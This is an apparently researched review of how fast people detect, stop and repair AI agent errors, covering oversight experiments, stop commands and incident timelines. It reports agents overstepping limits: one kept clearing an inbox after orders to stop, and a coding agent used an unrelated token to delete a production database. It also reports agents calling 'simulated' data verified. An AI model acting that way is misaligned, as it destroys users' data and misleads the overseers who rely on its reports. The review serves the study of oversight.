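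Many people who accepted wrong answers said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart makes the process easy to see, but an agent can follow a sensible series of steps and still carry one out badly. Evidence could also lead people to accept wrong answers. One person did so because the display offered support for every criterion they could think of.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a display that combined the checklist and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

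| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Average review time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average review time when the person spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in correct verdicts with the new display came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The published percentages and averages imply that they rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. They spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, leaving 46 percent undetected in both cases.

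Participants found the same number of errors 41 seconds sooner, but were more confident about the ones they missed. A company that measured only the time taken to find errors would have counted this as a clear improvement. With 12 participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, though the evidence for the rise in confidence is slightly stronger.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks reassured people, which may have been part of the problem. They filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported having met it. A checklist based on an independent source might work better, but they did not test one.

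### Watching live and reviewing finished work

The review times in these studies are only the last part of the detection latency. When an overseer returns to finished work, the full latency is:

detection latency = rest of the run + wait before the review + review time

Suppose an agent makes an error six minutes into a ten-minute run, and the overseer comes back 20 minutes after the run ends. If she then takes 230 seconds to spot the error, the detection latency is 4 minutes + 20 minutes + 3 minutes 50 seconds, or almost 28 minutes. The 41 seconds saved by the new display would shorten it by about 2 percent, far less than coming back sooner would.

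Watching live could remove nearly all of this delay, and many people try. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch for errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the running record hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. One of them regularly failed to notice that a run had finished, despite watching for it.

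The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time. They gave them small tasks, checked on them occasionally and reviewed the results. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, but an agent can make a mistake and still finish on time.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well live watching works. Dark patterns are web designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks by hand and oversaw eight done by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what it was doing.

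Overseers avoided the trick more often than people working alone for ten of the 16 kinds of dark pattern, equally often for four and less often for two. With harmful default settings, 80 percent of overseers avoided the trick, compared with 33 percent of people working alone. Overseers often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. This was a good way to stay safe, but they could not have said what was wrong, so a strict count of detections would leave out many of these cases.

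Watching the agent also led several people to look only at the product it had picked and overlook the alternatives. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something. The experiment may overstate how well people oversee a live agent, because pausing a recording is easier than stopping a live agent in time.

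Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee an agent on the live web using four strategies. The strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's interventions to the same extent. Preventing errors may be easier than helping people catch them.

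Many overseers work on something else and check on the agent from time to time. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 30 people who solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The experimenters had the agent put two wrong scores into each column of 16, with up to three columns in an eight-minute session. Participants lost 12 points for each wrong score left in the spreadsheet, four times what they earned for a correct one.

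| Display | Average errors in the spreadsheet | Task switches per session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with the agent | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| Chat plus a small window with text updates | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Sidekick: colours, screenshots, spoken summaries and replays | 1.3 | 12.5 |

The Sidekick display nearly halved the errors without making people switch more often. Many participants credited its colours, but the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so the colour was a good signal of a stuck agent but a poor one of a single wrong score. The replays and highlighted cells may have helped people more in finding isolated errors. The colour never changed in the display with text updates, and one participant said this made everything seem fine. Chang and colleagues counted errors but did not report how long each one stayed in the spreadsheet before someone corrected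 it.

Live watching has a further advantage when the instructions were vague. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and did not realise they cared about the brand until they saw its choice. An observer can step in before the purchase, while a later reviewer may have to return the toothpaste. These cases are hard to time because the log contains no moment when the agent went against its instructions, so researchers have to decide whether there was an error onset at all.

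People can find some of these gaps without watching the agent constantly. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that lists the decisions an agent makes on its own as the agent works. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice things they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also found it mentally tiring, especially when its suggestions got too far ahead of the agent.

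None of these experiments gave the same errors to live observers and to later reviewers, so nobody yet knows how many more errors people would catch by watching live. Live watching makes early detection possible, but a later reviewer has time to read carefully and can go back over a step. A careful review may be the better choice for an error that does no harm until someone uses the result, but it comes too late for a mistaken payment or deletion.

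### Experts and novices

In the coding experiment, participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Those who described themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the trend is plausible. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so knowing how to use an agent apparently does not teach people where its code is likely to be wrong.

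Dissanayake and colleagues also found that the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This is a practical problem because agents let people produce work they could not have done themselves and may be unable to judge. Pu and colleagues interviewed one user with no technical background who could not evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." Extra time would probably do little to help an overseer like that find errors.

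Experts can also notice things the software overlooks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a human expert and a team of AI agents. In the three experiments, 18, 8 and 18 percent of all corrections came from the expert catching errors made by others, and 18, 25 and 22 percent came from the lead agent doing the same. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the expert checked whether the results made physical sense.

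The expert made mistakes too, and once said that no data had been collected when the files were already on disk. The lead agent corrected this. The percentages leave out errors that everyone missed, but the kinds of errors the expert caught suggest that experts help most by knowing what a correct result should look like. The refund test required the same knowledge.

### The few measured times

Few experiments have timed people from the start of an agent's error until they noticed or interrupted it. The clearest figures come from *Mirror Eyes* (2025), which tested a robot rather than a software agent. Its 33 participants watched the robot work and told it to stop when it made a mistake. The robot had either plain eyes or "mirror eyes", which were meant to make its behaviour easier to understand at a glance.

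| Error | Plain eyes | Mirror eyes | Range across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first step | 5.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 2.4 to 12.7 seconds |
| In the second step | 15.8 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 4.3 to 19.6 seconds |

These are average times from when the robot's software began the action until the spoken stop command. They are closer to time to stop than to detection latency, although they leave out any delay before the robot obeyed. The second step came later in the action, so part of the 15 seconds had probably passed before there was anything wrong to see, and the longer times for that step do not mean that people reacted more slowly. The first-step average of about five seconds is a better guide to how fast people can stop a machine they are watching for mistakes.

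Detection times are very different when nobody is watching for a particular mistake. According to *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), people took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect past incidents in one AI agent system in everyday use, not counting any that nobody has found. The system's developers added an automatic observer that runs once a day and should catch a faulty output within 24 hours. It caught no real failures during its trial, so it has no measured detection time to compare with people's.

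*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which appears to describe the same system, attributes about 70 percent of the discoveries to people reading what the agent had sent them. One reader thought a digest looked shallow, and another asked why the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The readers noticed results that did not match their expectations, without a display designed for oversight or a planted error to look for. Detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

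## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

After an overseer notices an error, she still has to stop the agent and repair what it has done, and either step can take much longer than noticing the error. Few experiments have measured these steps. The best evidence comes from product documentation, logs of failed runs and published accounts of incidents, including one from 2012 that involved ordinary trading software.

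### From the stop request to the stop

The overseer first has to reach a working control, which may be on another device. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who collected the 695 incidents, found that people who regained control of a system generally did so through a different route from the one they used to instruct it. One man in Germany, who was away from home, could not use his phone to stop his Alexa speaker from playing loud music at 2 am. The music stopped when the police entered the flat and unplugged the speaker.

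The user also has to send the request to stop as a command. OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, handles ordinary messages and stop commands differently. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Steering queue*, an ordinary message sent during a run normally reaches the language model the next time the software calls it. The message may change what the agent does next, but a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that anything has stopped. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that cancel the run if the user sends them as the whole message, which include "stop" and "abort" but not "Please stop deleting my email".

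An ordinary message also has to wait for any action in progress to finish, and this wait can be longer than the average action. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's actions take 2 seconds and one in ten takes 62, for an average of 8 seconds. As with Brooker's outages, a message is most likely to arrive during a long action, so the average wait is E[X²] / (2E[X]), where X is the length of an action. Here that is 388 / 16, or about 24 seconds. An agent that issues a wrong refund every two seconds would issue another 12 in that time.

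An agent may already have actions queued when someone tries to stop it. If the OpenClaw agent has requested several actions in sequence and the first has started, the software skips the rest when a message is waiting, but actions requested in parallel all run. Queued actions can also be hard to see. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a trading agent whose dashboard an attacker had accessed. Nobody noticed the instructions queued there until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the account.

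Finally, the agent may have started other programs that keep running without it. In OpenClaw, ending these background processes takes a separate command, and the documented method is to ask the agent to do it, which is unreliable if the agent is malfunctioning. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, for another agent product, lists "/stop" as the command that ends all background processes. An overseer who has learned to stop one agent may therefore be wrong about what the same word does in another.

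### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens its record of the conversation to make room. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process, and the agent began clearing out the inbox. The software developer Willison (2026) republished her explanation and a screenshot of the chat.

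| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Not public | The agent removes the first email (error onset) |
| 6:00 pm | Yue asks what the agent is doing |
| 6:01 pm | She tells it not to do that |
| 6:02 pm | She tells it to stop and do nothing |
| 6:03 pm | She tells OpenClaw to stop, in capital letters |
| Not public | She reaches the Mac mini computer running the agent and ends the program |

The detection latency and time to stop are unknown because the start and end times are not public, but the screenshot shows that the agent was still working between one and three minutes after her first order to stop.

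The wording of her messages probably mattered. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), a test version numbered 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that cancel a run. So at least two of her orders had probably reached the agent as ordinary conversation. The longer list will help, but people in a hurry will still use phrases that are not on it. A button that ends the run would be safer, if it also works from a phone.

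Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The commands in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, where people can usually retrieve them for a while, so the loss may not have been permanent.

### Knight Capital and the cost of diagnosing first

The failure at the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is useful here, although it did not involve an AI agent, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it in detail. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an automated system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. When Knight installed new code on the system's eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, which no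 longer registered when a customer's order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages and misses one server |
| 1 August, 8:01 am | An internal system begins to email staff about an error |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, after 97 of these emails, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| Not public | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the problem worse |
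| About 10:15 am | The unwanted orders stop, after roughly 45 minutes |

The first visible evidence came in emails about 89 minutes before the first of these unwanted orders. The emails named the system and the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. If someone had acted on them, the unwanted orders might never have been sent.

People noticed quickly after the market opened that something was wrong, so they seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and stopping it. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

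Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. Removing the new code let the old function run on those seven servers, though it was a reasonable guess because the trouble had started just after the update. From 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades, or about 90,000 a minute. Knight lost over $460 million.

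The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such guidance would let people stop a system before they understand the fault. In the billing example, the overseer noticed the wrong refunds after 300 seconds, spent 120 seconds on diagnosis and took another 30 to stop the agent. If she had stopped it first, it would have issued 165 wrong refunds instead of 225. Stopping first could also have kept the smaller account from running out, which it did after 120 seconds. An overseer who saw the evidence at 60 seconds and began stopping the agent immediately would have finished at 90 seconds.

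Stopping first can also cause harm. Knight's system handled about 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares, so a needless shutdown would have disrupted many customers. An agent halted halfway through moving a set of files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Stopping first makes the most sense when the agent is repeating a harmful action and can safely pause between repetitions.

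### How an error spreads before anyone stops it

An agent that keeps running after an error may repeat it, write it into its plan, pass it to other agents and base later decisions on it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced with Claude, the system reused the faulty information a median of five times between the error's origin and its visible symptom. In 85 of the runs, the error spread from one part of the system to another. A common path was from one agent's belief to a message, then to another agent's action.

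How long an error took to surface depended on its type. Made-up facts took a median of five steps, usually because an agent soon reported them as results. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps, although there were only ten such runs.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An overseer reading the record might have caught many of these errors, but would have had to find the relevant line.

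Agents tried to recover from their errors in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these attempts fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the agent's next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one. An overseer who sees an agent change course should therefore not assume that it has corrected itself.

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple model to show why recovery matters so much. At each step, a run that contains an error has a chance r of recovering and a chance b of failing irreversibly. The probability that it recovers before it fails is:

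P(recovery) = r / (r + b)

The model's example values are invented. With r at 25 percent and b at 5 percent, 83 percent of errors end in recovery. If a clean run also has a 3 percent chance of a new error at each step, about 60 percent of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure, compared with about 10 percent if recovery is impossible.

By the same formula, a smaller share of errors ends in recovery when an agent gets faster and its overseer doesn't. Suppose all recovery comes from a person, and the agent now takes ten steps in the time it used to take for one. The chance of recovery per step falls from 25 to about 2.5 percent because the agent does more before the person can react, while the chance of irreversible failure per step stays at 5 percent. Only a third of errors then end in recovery, even though the agent is no more error-prone than before.

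The study covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover in general. The tasks were questions and programming problems in isolated test environments, and in 92 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system. The findings describe how errors spread within an agent's own work and do not cover the harder problem of payments, messages and deletions that affect other people.

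### Restoring, compensating and living with the result

The simplest repair is to restore a saved state, such as last night's copy of a database. This works only if the copy is recent enough and survived the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged, without rerunning the agents, that restoring the agent itself to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

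Restoring an agent can also cause new errors. If an agent pays a supplier and someone then restores it to a point before the payment, the money is still gone but the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. But an agent may word its second request slightly differently, and if the labels are derived from the text of the requests, they will not match.

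Retrying has the same problem, because a missing reply doesn't mean the action failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite two tests from 2026. In LIMBO, leading models repeated a write in 56 to 74 percent of the cases where it was still in progress or had been delivered twice. Putting a key on every write reduced the rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 percent of trials. Before repeating or reversing an action, an overseer should therefore check with the outside service what happened.

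When nobody can restore the earlier state, people can sometimes take a compensating action, such as refunding a wrong charge. A refund returns the money but does not undo harm that occurred in the meantime, such as a rent payment the customer missed while waiting. Compensating actions can also fail, for example if someone has closed the account.

Repair time usually grows with the number of wrong actions. In the billing example, staff needed three hours to reverse 225 refunds, or 48 seconds each. Stopping the agent before diagnosing the fault would have prevented 60 of those refunds and saved 48 minutes of repair.

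Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent at a financial services firm that exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left. Another agent, testing what it could do in a booking system, removed someone from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user and may not have known whom to ask for help.

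### PocketOS

The nine-second deletion of a production database mentioned earlier happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Most of the timings come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The coding agent was working in a test environment when a login problem held it up. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

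| Time since the deletion command | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends the command |
| 9 seconds | The database is gone, along with the backups in the same volume |
| Not public, but under 10 minutes | Crane notices |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane has alerted Railway's chief executive in public |
| More than 30 hours | Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data |
| Not public | Railway recovers the database |

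The error could also be said to start when the agent took the token, but the time of that step is not public either. Either way, Crane noticed the error faster than people usually notice silent failures in everyday use, but this made no difference to the deletion.

The repair took more than 12,000 times as long as the damage. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Customers then arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the next day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Recovering the original database would not have undone that disruption.

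Railway eventually recovered the deleted data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's API, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same 48-hour holding period to the API.

How reversible an action is may depend on what the service provider can do, which the overseer often does not know. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost one to the same kind of deletion. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee (2026) told that customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. But Railway had offsite disaster backups, and PocketOS got its data back.

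A later customer asked for the same rescue after a destructive command inside a database, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because Railway keeps safeguards against the deletion of a whole volume. The engineer Alexey Grigorev did recover his data after the coding agent Claude Code erased years of his course data. According to Fortune (2026), he restored it with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. Contacting the provider at once is therefore worthwhile, even when the documentation describes a deletion as permanent.

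### The 695 published incidents

In their larger collection, Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the system's contributions and high if the system led the work.

| What broke down | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to act | 60 | 6 | 54 |
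| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Those affected could not get an effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Incidents in the collection | 695 | 453 | 242 |

The contrast is clearest in the second row, where 54 of the 60 cases involved high autonomy. This is plausible because a chatbot's wrong answer often does no harm until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can delete a database itself. Failed stops with chatbots mostly involved the system continuing unwanted behaviour after the user objected, while those with agents involved actions such as deletions or dispatches continuing as people tried to halt them.

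These numbers are counts of published incidents, not rates, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between them. Their search also missed some relevant cases. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the same two databases hold roughly 230 more relevant cases. None of the 23 required a new category, so the list of breakdowns is probably more complete than the counts.

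The collection is missing most successful stops because it includes only cases that ended in failure or harm, and news reports rarely cover an agent that someone halts in time. The failure rate can't be calculated from the 42 failed attempts without knowing how many others succeeded.

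## What operating records show about correction times

Unlike collections of published incidents, routine operating records include many errors that someone caught in time, because software logs an agent's work whether or not anything goes wrong. They also cover far more people than any experiment. But companies keep these logs to run a product, not to measure how quickly people notice errors. The meaning of a correction time therefore depends on which events mark its start and end, and on which errors were never recorded.

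### Turns and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on how people use Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent. It divides this use into turns and times each one from when the agent starts working on a request until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so in ordinary use the agent soon stops by itself. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent can also take many actions in one turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 later sessions, up to April 2026, in which each request led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

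Users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. This is plausible, because a new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and so has little need to interrupt.

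The interruption rate is the share of turns that users interrupt, not the share of errors they detect, and they interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Even the largest group combines agent errors with cases where the user had left out information.

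The rate combines three unknown quantities:

interruption rate = e × c + o

Here e is the share of turns with an error, c is the share of those turns that users interrupt because of the error, and o is the share of all turns that users interrupt for other reasons. The invented values below all reproduce the published rates.

| Users | Turns with an error (e) | Errors leading to an interruption (c) | Other interruptions (o) | Interruption rate | Turns with an error but no interruption |
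|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 40% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Experienced, if they catch more errors | 10% | 80% | 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Experienced, if they set harder tasks | 20% | 40% | 1% | 9% | 12% |
| Experienced, if they are less patient | 10% | 40% | 5% | 9% | 6% |

The 9 percent interruption rate among experienced users could mean that they are better at catching errors, in which case far fewer errors get past them during a turn. It could also mean only that they set harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic mentions, in which case twice as many get past them.

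Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's later data, each request led to about five actions for novices at the task and 12 for experts. If every action carried the same 1 percent chance of an interruption, users would interrupt about 5 percent of five-action turns and 11 percent of 12-action turns. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as time spent with the product. But it shows that longer turns alone could produce a rise roughly as large as the one Anthropic found, even if users watched just as closely as before. Measuring interruptions per minute or per action would avoid this problem.

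Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as a good sign, and experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, and the success rate supports the first. But how often people intervene is weak evidence about oversight by itself, because either a rise or a fall can be interpreted as good news.

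### Objections after the agent has stopped

Counting interruptions also misses every error that the user notices after the turn ends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7 percent, they pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

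People objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was working. This fits the interviews, in which developers said they rarely watched their agents in real time. The most common type of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", and some of the corrections were probably matters of taste, so the 45.7 percent is not an error rate. A language model sorted the messages, and developers who publish their logs may be unusually demanding.

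*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, counts only problems that a developer visibly corrected. If a developer quietly fixes a small mistake in the editor, the log contains no complaint and the error goes uncounted. Small slips that are quick to repair are therefore more likely to be missing from the count than failures that make people protest.

### Fixes and reverts of merged code

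Public code projects keep records for much longer than a single session. A developer or agent proposes a change in a "pull request", and the change becomes part of the project when someone merges it. Researchers usually start timing at the merge, when an error may already be hours or days old.

Measuring correction times from when code is saved to a project's history leaves out the errors that were corrected fastest. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the complete transcripts behind a 21,000-line program that Claude had written. Tests caught a real error 14.3 percent of the times Claude generated code, and Claude fixed these errors before saving the code, so they don't appear in the project's history. This figure comes from one program and one developer and may be quite different elsewhere.

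Studies have used several events to mark the end of the correction time. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used a later pull request that fixed the specific change. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every added line in 182 projects until a later change altered or removed it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) included reverts, which undo an earlier change, among its outcomes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) used the removal of a newly added function or class.

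| Study | Event | Agents' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% of pull requests | 2.3% |
| Xia and Miller | Bug fix changes the line within 180 days | 4.0% of lines | 2.7% |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days | 6.1% (OpenAI's Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) of pull requests | 11.5% |
| Pham and Ghaleb | New function or class later removed | 7.3% | 4.1% |

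Most of these figures show how often errors are corrected, not how long correction takes. The best information on timing comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. If fixes had arrived at a steady pace, 23 percent would have come that early. The study leaves out anything fixed after day 30, so one week cannot be taken as the median time to fix an error. It also misses repairs made in a different file or included in a pull request with another main purpose.

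Pham and Ghaleb found that, among functions and classes that were later removed, the median time to removal was three days for those written by agents and 34 days for those written by people. More than 92 percent of what the agents had added had not been removed, so the three-day median does not describe how long agents' code typically lasts. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents' code disappears sooner partly because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly anyway. A removal therefore does not necessarily correct an error.

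The revert rate depends on how researchers count. For Claude Code, Kraishan found reverts after 10.5 percent of pull requests, while *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) gives a rate of 1.1 percent of commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. Kraishan searched for revert messages among later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method seems to count reverts of somebody else's changes to the same file, which would inflate the rate. It also misses faulty code that a developer rewrote without calling the change a revert.

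In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same code in 88 ways to test how much such choices matter. When every line counted as independent evidence, code from Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks, appeared to be changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. But lines in the same project often change together, and after allowing for this, only three of the 22 analyses still showed a difference. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely tended to last longer than human code.

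These analyses count any change to a line, including changes that add a feature. To isolate corrections, researchers must classify the purpose of each later commit. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes changed agents' lines at a rate 51 percent higher than they changed human lines, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 116 percent. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on which classifier they used.

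Agents' code still seems to need more fixes than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each fix addressed the original change, and found that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's in the same projects (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.39). Much of this code dates from 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

None of these records shows when a person noticed the error, or whether a person noticed it at all. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6 percent of the pull requests that fixed an agent's work were opened by that same agent. Xia and Miller found that humans wrote more than half of the bug fixes that changed agents' lines. In either case, a developer may have spotted the error and told the agent to repair it, or the agent may have found it without help, and the difference matters greatly for a study of oversight.

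### Vandalism on Wikipedia

Other fields have dealt with similar problems for longer. On Wikipedia, correction time runs from when someone saves a bad edit to when another editor or a program reverts it. The page's public history records both events, so researchers don't have to work out when the error began. The revert both stops the harm and repairs the page, although some readers may already have seen the bad edit. The measure leaves out bad edits that nobody reverts.

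*When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used this record to estimate how much an automated reverter contributed. ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from the English Wikipedia, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During these outages, the overall time to revert almost doubled.

A smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first. Geiger and Halfaker kept following these edits and found that errors were eventually reverted, but much more slowly, so the outages mainly changed how long they lasted. Someone who checked only briefly might have concluded that there was less vandalism, or that people were leaving it in place.

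A company with an automated monitor for its AI agents could make the same comparison whenever the monitor is out of service. This would show how quickly people find errors on their own, which is hard to tell while the monitor is running. The comparison works only if the agents' tasks stay much the same during the outage and the company tracks the errors for long enough afterwards. Switching off a monitor on purpose would be harder to justify when an agent can send payments or delete data.

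### Wrong-patient orders in hospitals

Errors are harder to find in hospital records, because an order for the wrong patient can look normal. *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (Adelman et al., 2013) looked for cases in which a clinician placed an order, canceled it within ten minutes, and then placed the same order for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events and found that about three quarters were real wrong-patient orders.

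The recorded time runs from the first order to its cancellation and cannot exceed ten minutes. The method therefore counts only errors that people caught quickly, leaving out orders that a nurse or pharmacist caught later and those that nobody caught, so it cannot show how long errors usually last. As with the interruption rate, if the count falls after a hospital changes its software, clinicians may be making fewer errors or noticing fewer of them.

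The method's great advantage is that nobody has to report a mistake. An AI agent's log could contain a similar pattern, such as a refund that an overseer cancels and then issues to another customer. The telephone calls are just as worth copying, because they revealed that about a quarter of the events had another explanation, such as a clinician changing their mind.

### Intruders in computer networks

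In computer security, "dwell time" is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. It is the closest of these measures to detection latency, because it ends at detection rather than repair. Investigators usually have to reconstruct the start from traces the intruder left, much as researchers trace an agent's error back through its log.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, reports that the median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered or that other firms investigated.

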